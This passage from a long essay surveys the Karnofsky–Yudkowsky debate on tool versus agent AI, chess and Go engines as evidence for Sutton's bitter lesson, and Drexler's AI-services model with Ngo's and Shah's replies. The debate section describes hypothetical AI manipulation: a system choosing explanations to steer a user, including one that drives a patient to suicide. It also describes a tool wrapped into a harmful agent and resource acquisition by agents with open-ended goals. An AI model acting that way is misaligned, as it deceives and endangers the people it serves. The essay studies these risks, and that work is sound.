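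Karnofsky answered three objections in advance. The first was that advanced AI would rewrite its own code and so become an agent. He replied that people could run a self-improvement process for a set number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. The second was that a tool would have to act to gather data. He wrote that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. The third was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over rivals. He allowed that they might, but thought that such people would ignore safety research too, so the remedy was to stop them from launching the agent.

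### Tallinn's doubts about the calculating step

Karnofsky had worked out much of this a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. Their phone call and follow-up emails appear in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), where Karnofsky sketched his imagined tool as a short program. The program goes through every possible action, predicts each outcome from a fixed body of data, scores it against what the user wants, and reports the action with the highest score.

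Tallinn worried mainly about the prediction step. A machine able to predict the results of any action would have to be extremely capable, and he feared that the sketch hid every difficulty inside one function. He questioned how such a machine would answer a very hard question, and what would keep it from taking harmful steps to find the answer. Karnofsky saw no such risk because he pictured prediction as a formula applied to data, and computers already calculate complicated formulas without interfering in the world.

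Yudkowsky had earlier argued, much like Tallinn, that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to learn and pick good answers out of an enormous number of possible ones. Karnofsky quotes this claim in a passage that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces. He found it vague and thought it didn't explain why ordinary software could calculate so much while remaining a tool.

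The disagreement is about what kind of process the calculating step is. Unlike a fixed formula, a research process involves many choices about how to proceed, such as which experiments to run, what programs to write and how much computing to use. Some of those choices could affect the world before the system displays any result. Karnofsky's two instruction sets fit a fixed formula well but describe little of the research process.

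Tallinn also pointed out that the tool could easily be turned into an agent. Someone could write a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension would probably be trivial. He called the tool "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. But he argued that the danger would come from the user, and that a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people would be safe.

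### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, published a reply to Karnofsky in 2012. Part of it defended the institute against the charge of neglect. He wrote that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other prominent figures in AI had not found the tool proposal obvious either, and that building such a tool safely would take much the same skills as building a safe agent. His other points address the argument itself.

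Yudkowsky disputed that most software makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and factory robots move without waiting for human approval. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought that people overlook such software because they mostly notice the small part they interact with. Designers usually don't require human approval because it isn't worth the delay.

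This counts against Karnofsky's statement that software usually runs as a tool, and so against using it to choose a default picture, but it doesn't refute his statement that software *can* run as a tool. An engineer could make a car's stability control display its advice instead of acting on it, although the car would skid before the driver could read it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later made the disadvantages of such delays central to its argument. Yudkowsky's examples also act within tight limits, so they are poor evidence for open-ended optimisation.

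He also objected to the step that goes through every possible action. Even a route planner can't do that. It might use *A\* search*, which explores the most promising partial routes first. A faster variant, weighted A\*, ranks each point on the map by

f = g + w × h

where *g* is the cost of getting there, *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost that never comes out too high, and *w* is a number of at least 1. With *w* = 1 the method finds the cheapest route. A larger *w* usually saves time, but the route can then cost up to *w* times as much as the cheapest. If the fastest route takes 40 minutes and *w* is 1.5, the program may return one that takes an hour.

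The result a person sees therefore depends on how the program searched for options as well as how it scored them. This matters little for a road map, where the error has a known limit and the driver can see roughly what she is getting. Yudkowsky thought that nobody would have a comparable guarantee for a planner meant to solve problems of every kind, and that its answer would reflect whatever kinds of plan the search happened to find easily. This is a fair correction to Karnofsky's sketch, but it doesn't change the distinction between displaying a result and acting on it.

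Yudkowsky used Deep Blue to illustrate a harder problem with the display step. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is an enormous tree of possible continuations, with a score at the end of each. At 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue would examine about 23 billion in three minutes. A person looking at one position a second would need more than 700 years to review them. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, and no human can confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted.

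In the discussion that followed, Karnofsky answered that he couldn't make sense of a printout of Google Maps' calculations either, yet the map on the screen helps him understand what the program predicts and why. He has a point, and people can also test a recommendation without following the reasoning behind it. A laboratory could make the protein and study it, and another chess program could look for a refutation of the pawn move.

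Such tests help much less when people can try a plan only once, or when its consequences go far beyond what the display shows. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* illustrated this with a joke. A user asks for peace on earth, and the machine prompts him to press Enter. He does so with no idea what he is approving, and two years later there is peace, but only crickets are left.

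Yudkowsky argued that requiring the machine to produce explanations people can understand would give it a new thing to optimise. To choose a good explanation, it would have to model the user, predict what he would believe after reading each possible text, and select a text on that basis, which would make the display an action chosen for its effect on a person.

The risk depends on how the machine scores the explanations. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, adapted from a reader's comment, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon. In despair he takes his own life, which ends the disease at no cost. The prediction comes true partly because the machine made it. If the machine scored explanations by how well things turned out for the user instead of by accuracy, it might tell him something false that led him to do what it rated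 as good.

This is a serious objection to the claim that we have no reason to expect deception from a program that only calculates and displays. But it applies only if the program chooses its display by predicting how the user will react. As Karnofsky describes it, Google Maps draws its best-scoring route on a map. Watson could have shown its five best answers and their scores in the same layout every time. Karnofsky's claim holds up well when the format is fixed. A fixed format suits simple answers, though, and users most need an explanation tailored to them when a plan is very complicated.

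### The premises that depend on how people built the systems

Yudkowsky doubted that Google Maps was a useful precedent, since it was far less complex than the human brain. He complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the family of past cases that suits its conclusion. Karnofsky still wanted to know what exactly would make advanced AI so different from ordinary software. Sutton's essay, published seven years later, offers one possible answer by giving a reason to expect the methods behind some past successes to be replaced, though it can affect only premises that depend on methods.

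The argument from narrowness assumes that later AI will grow one task at a time. Brooks's account of the preparation each problem needed explains why this seemed reasonable. If people must design the input code, training data and network anew for every task, they will get one narrow system per task. This reason for the assumption weakens if general methods come to need less of that work.

Here a defender of the bitter lesson has to show that a single learning system can take on many tasks without people preparing each one. The success of learning over hand-coded knowledge doesn't show this, because AlphaGo learned and stayed narrow. Sutton's history doesn't bear on the other premises, which describe either systems that already existed or the breadth a machine would need to supplant humanity. Bundy's comparison with aircraft also partly holds, since people might prefer cheap specialised machines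 even when they could build general ones.

The vulnerable premise in the argument from separability is that more intelligent software will keep calculation as a distinct step that people can display. Karnofsky's emails to Tallinn show that this premise rested largely on a particular view of how programmers succeed. He knew that a program given only the rules of chess could in theory reach superhuman skill by trial and error. But as he understood the history, people had written the right algorithm themselves and run it on hardware with abilities they lacked. He believed that the overwhelming majority of useful superhuman programs were made in roughly this way.

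He expected general intelligence to follow the same course. He argued that trial and error works for chess because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, but that nobody could simulate the whole world. People would therefore have to understand what general intelligence consists of and then write it down. If they did, they would presumably know where in the program the calculation ended and the action began. Sutton's advice to stop writing such complexity in by hand directly challenges this expectation.

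Karnofsky himself moved in this direction before Sutton's essay appeared. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he recalls guessing that the tool–agent distinction explained why so few AI experts shared the institute's worries. He came to think there was no established field of experts on the question. His longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Karnofsky, 2016), adds a technical reason. With reinforcement learning, it seemed, an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both deep learning and reinforcement learning also made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its results.

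A trained network may turn a situation straight into an action, with no list of options and predicted consequences for anyone to inspect. People can still have the network print the action and wait for approval, so the premise that they can replace acting with displaying still holds when the method changes, though there may be much less to display. In 2016, Karnofsky still saw potential in tools, but he thought the approach was more likely to prove infeasible than he had once believed.

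## How search and learning replaced hand-coded knowledge

In 1997 Deep Blue scored chess positions with a formula whose weights its builders had mostly set by hand. In 2023 the developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, deleted their hand-written formula and left the scoring to a neural network. The methods that made this possible came to chess from Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

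### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, used two neural networks instead of a formula like Deep Blue's. A *policy network* suggested moves and a *value network* predicted the winner. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that these networks learned from the moves of human experts and from self-play. AlphaGo's designers also gave it a few hand-made features describing the position.

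AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and learned without any human games. According to DeepMind (2017), it received only the positions of the black and white stones, with no hand-made features, used one network instead of two, and did without *rollouts*, the fast random games that other Go programs used to help judge a position. After three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). Because the designers had also changed the inputs, the network and the search, nobody can tell from the score how much the human games had held AlphaGo back.

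AlphaGo Zero still relied on the fact that a Go position has the same value when the board is rotated or reflected, which let its designers make eight training positions out of each one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped this technique when they built AlphaZero because chess lacks these symmetries. Pawns only move forward, and castling differs on the two sides of the board. They also stopped tuning the search for a particular game. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with the same settings, except for a noise level that depended on the usual number of legal moves.

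AlphaZero received the rules, a grid-shaped input that matched the board, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of a game. It had no piece values, opening book, endgame tables or rules for extending the search, all of which Deep Blue had. During training, it found the twelve most popular human openings on its own.

### How AlphaZero trained itself

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and produces a probability *P* for each move and a single number *v*, which forecasts the result. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The network starts with random settings, so its first games are close to random. Training then repeats a cycle:

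1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the program has not yet examined.
2. The network scores the new position, and the program adds that score to a running average for every move along the line.
3. The program picks its move at random, in proportion to how often the simulations tried each one. It plays both sides this way until the game ends.
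4. The rules of the game determine the result, *z*.
5. A training step adjusts the network so that *v* moves closer to *z*, and each *P* moves closer to the share of simulations that the move received.
6. The adjusted network plays the next games.

If π is a move's share of the simulations, the training step reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log P

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large.

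The simulations are a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*. They favour moves that have scored well so far, moves that the network rates highly and moves that they have seldom tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. Without a term that hardly matters until a search is very long, each simulation takes the move with the highest value of

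Q + 1.25 × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here *Q* is the move's average score on a scale from 0 to 1, *N* is the number of simulations that have tried it, and *T* is the total number of simulations so far.

Suppose 100 simulations have tried only two moves. Move A has an average of 0.55 from 80 tries, and the network gave it a probability of 0.6. Move B has an average of 0.50 from 20 tries and a probability of 0.4. The formula gives about 0.64 for A and 0.74 for B, so the next simulation tries B, although A has the better average. If B turns out well and ends up with 70 per cent of the simulations, training moves the network's probabilities for A and B from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.3 and 0.7. The network will then give B a higher probability at the start of a search from a similar position.

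The cycle works because the search plays much better than the network does alone, which gives the network a stronger player to imitate. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured the difference with AlphaZero's fully trained networks. The policy output alone reached an Elo rating of 1777, while AlphaZero with 400 simulations a move reached 2470. A player with that advantage should score about 98 per cent of the points against the other.

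### AlphaZero's match with Stockfish

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours of training. That time understates the computation involved, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games throughout, for a total of about 20,000 chip-hours. The finished program then played Stockfish 100 games at one minute per move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. At shogi, it beat Elmo, a champion program, by 90 games to 8, with two draws.

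AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish and 126 million for Deep Blue. But it did much more calculation on each position, and its training had already used a great deal of computing over 44 million games. This is consistent with the bitter lesson, which is about how much computing a method can use, not how many positions it examines.

Silver and colleagues suggest that how AlphaZero combined its scores also mattered. A neural network makes occasional large errors. Suppose four positions are all worth 0, but the network scores them +0.5, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.5. A program that takes the highest score, as minimax does on its own turn, will overestimate their value as +0.5. The average is 0, the correct value. AlphaZero's search averages the scores, so many such errors cancel out.

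Researchers had tried learned evaluation in chess long before this. NeuroChess, a program from the mid-1990s, used a neural network with 175 hand-made input features and won 13 per cent of its games against the program GnuChess. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that in 1997 Deep Blue would have easily beaten any program built on AlphaZero's approach. NeuroChess's results lend his guess some support. Sutton notes that learning did not play a large part in Deep Blue. For a team that wanted to beat Kasparov that year, hand-coding chess knowledge was probably the right decision.

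### MuZero and the rules of the game

AlphaZero used the rules as a perfect simulator to work out the position after each imagined move. MuZero had to learn its own simulator. One part of its network turns the position into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third part predicts good moves and the likely result. The search then runs entirely on hidden states.

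In training, MuZero takes a position from a game it has already played, follows the next five moves in its hidden states, and compares its predictions with what happened. The network only has to predict the reward, the result and the moves the search favored, so its hidden states don't have to resemble a board.

Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. They also trained it on 57 Atari video games, and it outscored the previous best program in 42 of them.

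| Program | What it learned from | What people stopped supplying | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Human games and self-play | A hand-written formula for scoring positions | The rules, human games, a few hand-made features |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play | Human games, hand-made features, rollouts | The rules, the symmetries of the board |
| AlphaZero | Self-play | Symmetries, search settings tuned to one game | The rules, a board-shaped input, a limit on game length |
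| MuZero | Self-play or video games | The rules during search | Legal moves in the actual position, results or scores, the form of the input |

### Stockfish's learned evaluation

In a February 2026 review of Sutton's essay, Econlib calls game-playing AI a clean natural experiment and gives AlphaZero as the example. AlphaZero's match with Stockfish was less clean, because the two programs differed in search and hardware as well as in how they scored positions. Stockfish's later history is a better test, because its developers kept alpha-beta search and replaced the formula that scored positions.

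Stockfish's hand-written evaluation formula was replaced by a small neural network of a type called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Programmers first used this type of network for shogi. A move changes only a few squares, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough to use in a search through millions of positions. The old formula is about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's wiki as cited in the Lichess post *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow ie chess interpretation before compression*. With that gap, the version with the network would score about 81 per cent of the points against the version with the formula. Stockfish contained both for a time, but its developers removed the formula in the summer of 2023 and announced a fully neural evaluation in the release notes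 for version 16.1.

Human chess knowledge still contributed to this. Ruoss and colleagues point out that the network learned from scores produced by an earlier Stockfish, which used the hand-written formula. Stockfish computed those scores by searching ahead, and a formula that scores a position wrongly when applied to it directly often leads to the right score when applied to positions a few moves later. This is probably how the network surpassed the formula.

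*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls Stockfish 17 the strongest chess engine of its time. The release notes show that the developers had removed Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation before version 17, although the paper describes the engine as having one. The leading program in 2025 therefore combined alpha-beta search, which Deep Blue also used, with a learned way of scoring positions.

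### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a program could play chess without explicit search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the estimates. Their program plays by scoring each legal move once and choosing the one with the highest score.

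The largest version, with 270 million adjustable numbers, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299. The researchers suggest that the ratings differ because people resign hopeless positions while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. Bigger versions did better, and the smallest, with 9 million, reached 2054 against programs.

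The transformer still needed Stockfish's help in some winning positions. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between plans and end up with a draw, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves. In their tournament, the transformer reached an Elo rating of 2299 and Stockfish reached 2711. At that gap, the transformer would be expected to score less than a tenth of the points against Stockfish. The transformer also depended on search for its training data, which Stockfish had produced by searching in advance.

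Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method, also plays well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a Leela network called BT4 and describes its play from the policy network alone as grandmaster level. In the paper's own test against a person, BT4 won five games against a player rated a little over 2100, which is far below grandmaster level.

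### From Watson to language models

A language model uses one network, trained mainly to predict text, in place of Watson's many parsers, search components and scorers. It takes the Nixon clue as text and produces an answer as text, without a separate hand-written component to work out who pardoned whom.

Econlib describes the same change in language processing as a whole. Earlier systems emphasised rules based on linguistics, while OpenAI's GPT-3 and its successors use a generic design and very large amounts of data and computing. According to the review, their performance has improved more reliably with scale than with clever design.

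This comparison is about methods and doesn't score the two kinds of system on the same clues. A language model also doesn't automatically provide a confidence estimate like Watson's. Econlib cites a 2026 paper in which the economist Joshua Gans models AI systems that answer one question well and a similar one confidently but wrongly. In his model, scale raises the average quality of answers, but surprising errors remain.

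### The reply as an argument

With this history filled in, the reply to the argument from bounded tools runs as follows:

1. General methods that use growing computing eventually replace the hand-coded parts of AI systems.
2. The limits of Deep Blue and Watson came from their hand-coded parts.
3. So their limits do not predict what later systems will be like.

The programmer George Hotz, who writes as geohot, defends something like the claim that search and learning replace hand-coded knowledge. In *where the bitter lesson ends*, geohot (2024) makes fun of the idea that a chess engine needs a "bishop guy", or a self-driving car a "cone guy", to write the code for one kind of object. He argues that human DNA contains nothing about traffic cones and people learn about them from experience, so a driving program should too. His argument is about how to build a machine that drives, and it doesn't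 cover whether the machine would pursue anything beyond driving.

### How far hand-coded parts get replaced

Chess and Go are good evidence that search and learning replaced hand-coded knowledge. The network that replaced Stockfish's hand-written formula was much stronger with the same kind of search, and AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. But this doesn't show that hand-written knowledge had become useless. Silver and colleagues thought some of Stockfish's techniques would probably have made AlphaZero stronger, but left them out to study pure self-play.

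Brooks, in his 2019 reply to Sutton, objected that learning only moves human design to another place. His main example was the convolutional network, which is widely used for image recognition. People build into it the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. He thought training would take many times more computation if the network had to learn this from data. People also choose and label the training examples, which he considered just as much a way of building in knowledge. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) adds that current networks still lack some useful assumptions, such as that an object remains the same object when rotated.

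Chess provides evidence for Brooks's view. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by members of the Leela team, cites work in which carefully chosen inputs and training targets improved a chess network. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that chess-specific adaptations let Leela's transformers beat theirs at a similar size and with less computing. If people must redesign the network for every task, as Brooks said they did for most problems, learned systems will stay about as narrow as hand-coded ones.

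Brooks is right that people still do much of the work, but AlphaZero shows that what they now build in can be less tied to a single task. Its network came from Go, and Silver and colleagues explain why it suited chess less well. In Go, the rules are the same all over the board and the connections between neighbouring stones matter most, while in chess a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish at chess with this network. Unlike a rule about rooks, which is useful only in chess, a general assumption like the one built into this network leaves a system free to learn many tasks.

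Nielsen's objection about problems outside Sutton's four cases also covers operating systems and pocket calculators. People still program these by hand, and training a network to add would bring no benefit. Nielsen quotes a more precise limit from Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thought the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics. Rezende thought the rapid progress in physics and protein folding came from combining learning with known symmetries. Judging a chess position and understanding a clue both depend on knowledge that is hard to express. The claim that search and learning replaced hand-coded knowledge is therefore too broad, but it holds for the parts of Deep Blue and Watson that matter here.

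AlphaZero was given the rules of the game, so critics can also object that it didn't really start from nothing. But the rules define the task and contain no advice about how to win, and MuZero shows that the search can work without them. MuZero still received the legal moves in the actual position and a clear result at the end, and it could play as many practice games as its designers had the computing power to run. Few tasks outside games offer all three.

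MuZero's Atari results suggest that lacking a perfect simulator can limit the benefit of longer searches. In Go, MuZero kept improving with much longer searches than it had used in training. In the Atari games, it stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues say this may be because its learned predictions were less accurate in those games.

### Whether hand-coding caused the limits

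The claim that hand-coding caused the limits of Deep Blue and Watson is largely correct if "limits" means limits on skill. Stockfish's formula held it back by about 250 points, and Watson's progress depended mostly on its engineers' ideas.

It is much weaker if the limit in question is narrowness. AlphaZero had almost none of the chess knowledge that people wrote into Deep Blue, yet Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. The training method had become general enough to produce players of chess, shogi or Go, but each player was still a specialist, as Bundy's example of AlphaGo had suggested.

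Language models became much broader because a single course of training covered many tasks. A collection of text contains arithmetic, translations, legal arguments and records of chess games, and a network that predicts all of it has to learn something about each. Ruoss and colleagues included one of these models, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, in their chess tests, although OpenAI had not built it to play chess. Its rating of 1755 against other programs on Lichess was far below that of a specialised engine, but it solved 66.5 per cent of the chess puzzles, compared with 56.1 per cent for AlphaZero's policy network without search.

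Language models' breadth depended on the change Sutton describes, because nobody could have written separate code for everything they do. But it also required training data on many subjects, which AlphaZero never had. The reply's conclusion about narrowness is therefore sound, but its argument is incomplete. Deep Blue and Watson are poor evidence that later AI systems will each handle only one task, and the best reason to think so is that language models already handle many.

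AlphaZero's designers dropped the hand-written chess knowledge, but they still restricted the program to legal moves and gave it the result of the game as its only goal. The conclusion therefore doesn't extend to the machines' goals or the actions open to them.

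## Separate bounded services or one system trained end to end

Language models already handle many tasks, so the fact that Deep Blue and Watson each did one job is no longer enough to support a forecast of bounded AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made a forecast that doesn't depend on those machines in *Reframing Superintelligence* (January 2019). He argues that AI could outperform people at practically every task and still be a collection of separate systems with limited jobs, which he calls *comprehensive AI services*. These systems can learn what they know, so the defeat of hand-coded knowledge doesn't by itself count against his forecast.

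### How bounded services could add up to general ability

A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a book or driving a car to an address, with bounded resources. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, it may act without asking anyone. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) compares services to physical machines. One human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers did better by building the car, the crane and the gun separately.

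Drexler bases the model on how developers work. They pick a task, choose an objective, train a system and test it before release. If a product needs both vision and planning, they build a component for each and connect them. AI could also take over every step of this work. Once there are services for designing networks, training them and testing the results, the collection of services can produce a new one whenever somebody needs it. The collection then has general ability even if no single service does, and it can speed up AI research without any machine rewriting itself.

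Translation shows how much a bounded service might know. Google trained its translation network on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and an ideal translator would need to understand sport, technical subjects and human motives. Yet the program only turns one text into another, and its goal is limited to the sentence it is translating. Drexler limits a service's objective, actions and time span, but not its knowledge.

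Drexler uses the limit on time to answer a well-known worry about AI systems acquiring resources. He recalls Marvin Minsky's remark, from about 1990, that a machine asked to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued that a wide range of goals give an agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler replies that this applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A program with one second to translate a sentence gains nothing from a data centre that would take a year to build. He adds that developers can train a system in ways that suppress wasteful planning as well as wasteful action.

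No service in this model has the task of optimising the whole future. Together, the services would still tend to gain resources and improve their technology, because people pay for useful services and competition rewards better ones. Drexler compares them to the global economy, which does the same although no single agent directs it.

### Ngo's objection to boundaries that people draw

Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing his reply, *Comments on CAIS*, on 12 January 2019. Ngo thinks services will probably replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that can do nearly all of them, but he doubts that services will remain the best design. His view of structure designed by people is similar to Sutton's, though he published it two months before Sutton's essay appeared.

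Ngo's main objection is that Drexler's model requires people to specify how the work is divided, or at least understand the divisions, because each service performs a known task. Ngo expects such systems to lose to ones that learn their own divisions, because people don't understand which internal structures work best. He noted that end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on the final task, was already beating other approaches on the simpler problems of the time.

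Ngo uses writing his own essay as an example. He kept an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revised that impression as he wrote, and drew on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how to divide this work between one service that understands an idea and another that writes about it. Training might still produce a system with distinct parts, but those parts might not match tasks that anyone could name. If any useful part counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would count too, and Drexler's model would no longer exclude the unified agent it was meant to replace.

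He also expects economic pressure to merge services. People use many of the same mental abilities for law, medicine and management. If a hundred services need those abilities, building them once may be cheaper than building them a hundred times. A merged system that learned new jobs quickly would also save the cost of retraining.

Ngo argues that more powerful services are harder to ensure are safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

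To run a company's supply chain well, a service may have to plan months ahead and predict how suppliers and governments will behave, so calling its task "bounded" does little to limit the abilities it needs. The company could instead use a hundred small services that are easy to check, but something would have to coordinate them. People may be too slow. An *overseer* service could do it, but Ngo thinks it would need broad knowledge of the world and enough time to carry out complex plans, which brings back the original safety problem.

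He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too. They would then disagree about how well such an overseer performs, which is an empirical question. Ngo's dilemma therefore doesn't refute the services model, but it shows that coordination is the part that most needs evidence.

### Drexler's answer on end-to-end training

In his report, Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning had produced startling advances by training black-box systems end to end, directly from rewards. If this method also turned out to be the best way to build very broad systems, people might be unable to identify those systems' separate abilities, let alone train and test each one. But he gives two main reasons to doubt that it will be the best way.

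A game supplies a score to train on, but it is much less clear what single objective would efficiently teach a general system to converse, drive and do AI research. Drexler points out that researchers had trouble transferring what a system learned even between similar games. He sees no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system to do radically different tasks.

Training on one task can also leave out information that matters for that task. A system that learns only from driving may predict children badly because it seldom sees them chase balls into roads. Children often chase balls in playgrounds, so a component that learns about people in many settings could help the car and many other services. Drexler similarly expects a system for theoretical physics to do better with access to a specialist in mathematics than if it had to discover the mathematics itself.

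He also accepts that developers could train both ordinary and managerial components by reinforcement learning and integrate them deeply. Ngo accepts that a unified system may have modules. They still disagree about whether the best systems will have boundaries that correspond to tasks people recognise.

Language models have since weakened the objection about many ends, because they learned many tasks from the single objective of predicting text. Drexler's report already described an early sign of this, a Google network trained to translate between twelve language pairs. It had no more parameters than Google's model for a single pair, and it performed reasonably close to the best single-pair models.

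In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one language model could provide many. He also noted that developers adapt general models to focused roles through further training and instructions. His revised view keeps the idea of bounded tasks but gives up much of the earlier case for separate systems.

### When structure should win

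Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, published a summary of Drexler's report on 8 January 2019. Shah thought services would come before a unified agent, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected the unified agent to do better at most tasks once someone could build it. He set out a more precise version of this view about two years later.

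For any task, Shah proposed, there is some level of data, model size and computing at which a system trained end to end outperforms a structured one. Below that level, structure usually wins. The threshold differs between tasks and rises with their difficulty. If we treat the three resources as a single quantity *C*, and write *C\**(*d*) for the threshold of a task with difficulty *d*, end-to-end training wins when

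C > C\*(d)

Suppose the threshold is 10 units for sorting customer complaints, 100 for writing a short program and 10,000 for a month-long research project. Developers with 50 units should sort complaints with one trained system, but use a structured system to write programs. With 500 units, they should switch to end-to-end training for writing programs too. By then a structured system may be able to attempt the research project, which nobody could automate before.

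The hardest tasks AI can do at any given date will therefore tend to need structured systems, even though end-to-end training eventually does better on each task. The evidence will seem to favor Ngo if one follows a single task for ten years, and Drexler if one looks each year at the hardest tasks AI can do. Shah expected this pattern to last until about human-level AI and a little beyond. On this account, a dangerous ability could well appear first in a structured system, where people have a better chance of inspecting the intermediate steps.

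Shah's claim is about performance on the kinds of cases the system was trained on. He thought structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar ones. The account is also hard to test because it gives no way to calculate a threshold in advance. If a structured system performs better, a defender can say that the threshold hasn't been reached yet. An experiment that keeps the task fixed and varies the strength of the model partly avoids this problem.

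### Harnesses around strong models

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. It studies harnesses, the programs that manage a language model's work, for machine-learning engineering. In this task, an AI system receives a dataset and must build a program that makes good predictions from it. The main test, MLE-bench, uses past competitions from the website Kaggle and awards medals based on how the system compares with the human entrants. Each system had the same graphics processor and a fixed amount of time, usually 24 hours.

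They first varied what the model could do for itself. In one version, the model wrote a complete program as text, and the harness ran it and returned any error messages. In the other, the model could open files, run code and fix mistakes as it worked. Giving the model this access made a larger difference than anything else they measured, and it helped weak models as well as strong ones.

The researchers then let the model make repeated attempts and compared four rules for choosing where each attempt should start. One always continued from the latest solution, another continued from the best so far, a third balanced promising solutions against neglected ones, and the fourth started afresh each time. The largest difference between any two rules was 2.71 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.44 to +6.60, so the data are compatible with no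 difference.

Next they removed the rules. Their own system, Malena, is a single session in which the model decides what to try and receives a short prompt to continue whenever it stops. It won medals significantly more often than any of the four rules. On a set of 14 competitions, the researchers also added ways of coordinating several agents:

| Arrangement | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| One Malena session | 55.7% |
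| One session that can delegate to helper agents | 45.2% |
| Three independent sessions on the same machine | 52.4% |
| Three sessions that can send each other messages | 33.3% |

The uncertainty is large with so few competitions, but none of these additions significantly improved on the single session.

Brilliantov and colleagues also compared Malena with four published harnesses on 30 competitions. With the language model GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5 per cent of them, compared with 47.1 per cent for the best of the others. On a separate set of 40 scientific research tasks, with the model Kimi K3, Malena beat the best published result on 26.7 per cent, about the same as the 27.1 per cent for a harness called AiScientist. No published harness was significantly better than Malena with any of the strong models.

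The records of Malena's work suggest why. The model built one complete solution, then spent the rest of the session changing parts of it and reusing code that already worked. It tried both familiar and unusual techniques, so it was doing much of the searching that other harnesses prescribe. Resending the session's growing history at every step made the model more expensive to use. With GLM 5.2, it cost about $12.12 per run, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist. Renting the graphics processor for a day cost more than either, between $24 and $85.

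These results support Ngo's expectation that divisions of labour designed by people will stop helping, and agree with the earlier experiments on theorem proving. They also slightly support Shah's threshold. With the smaller model Gemma 4 31B, an elaborate harness called MLEvolve outperformed Malena on average, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The models may have seen some of the public competitions in training, although the researchers checked for this.

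The experiment is weaker evidence about end-to-end training, because the researchers changed the programs around finished models and didn't train a new system on the whole task. Malena also fits Drexler's definition of a service, since it has one competition to enter, one machine to use and a day to finish. The results count against dividing the work in advance but are compatible with limiting the job.

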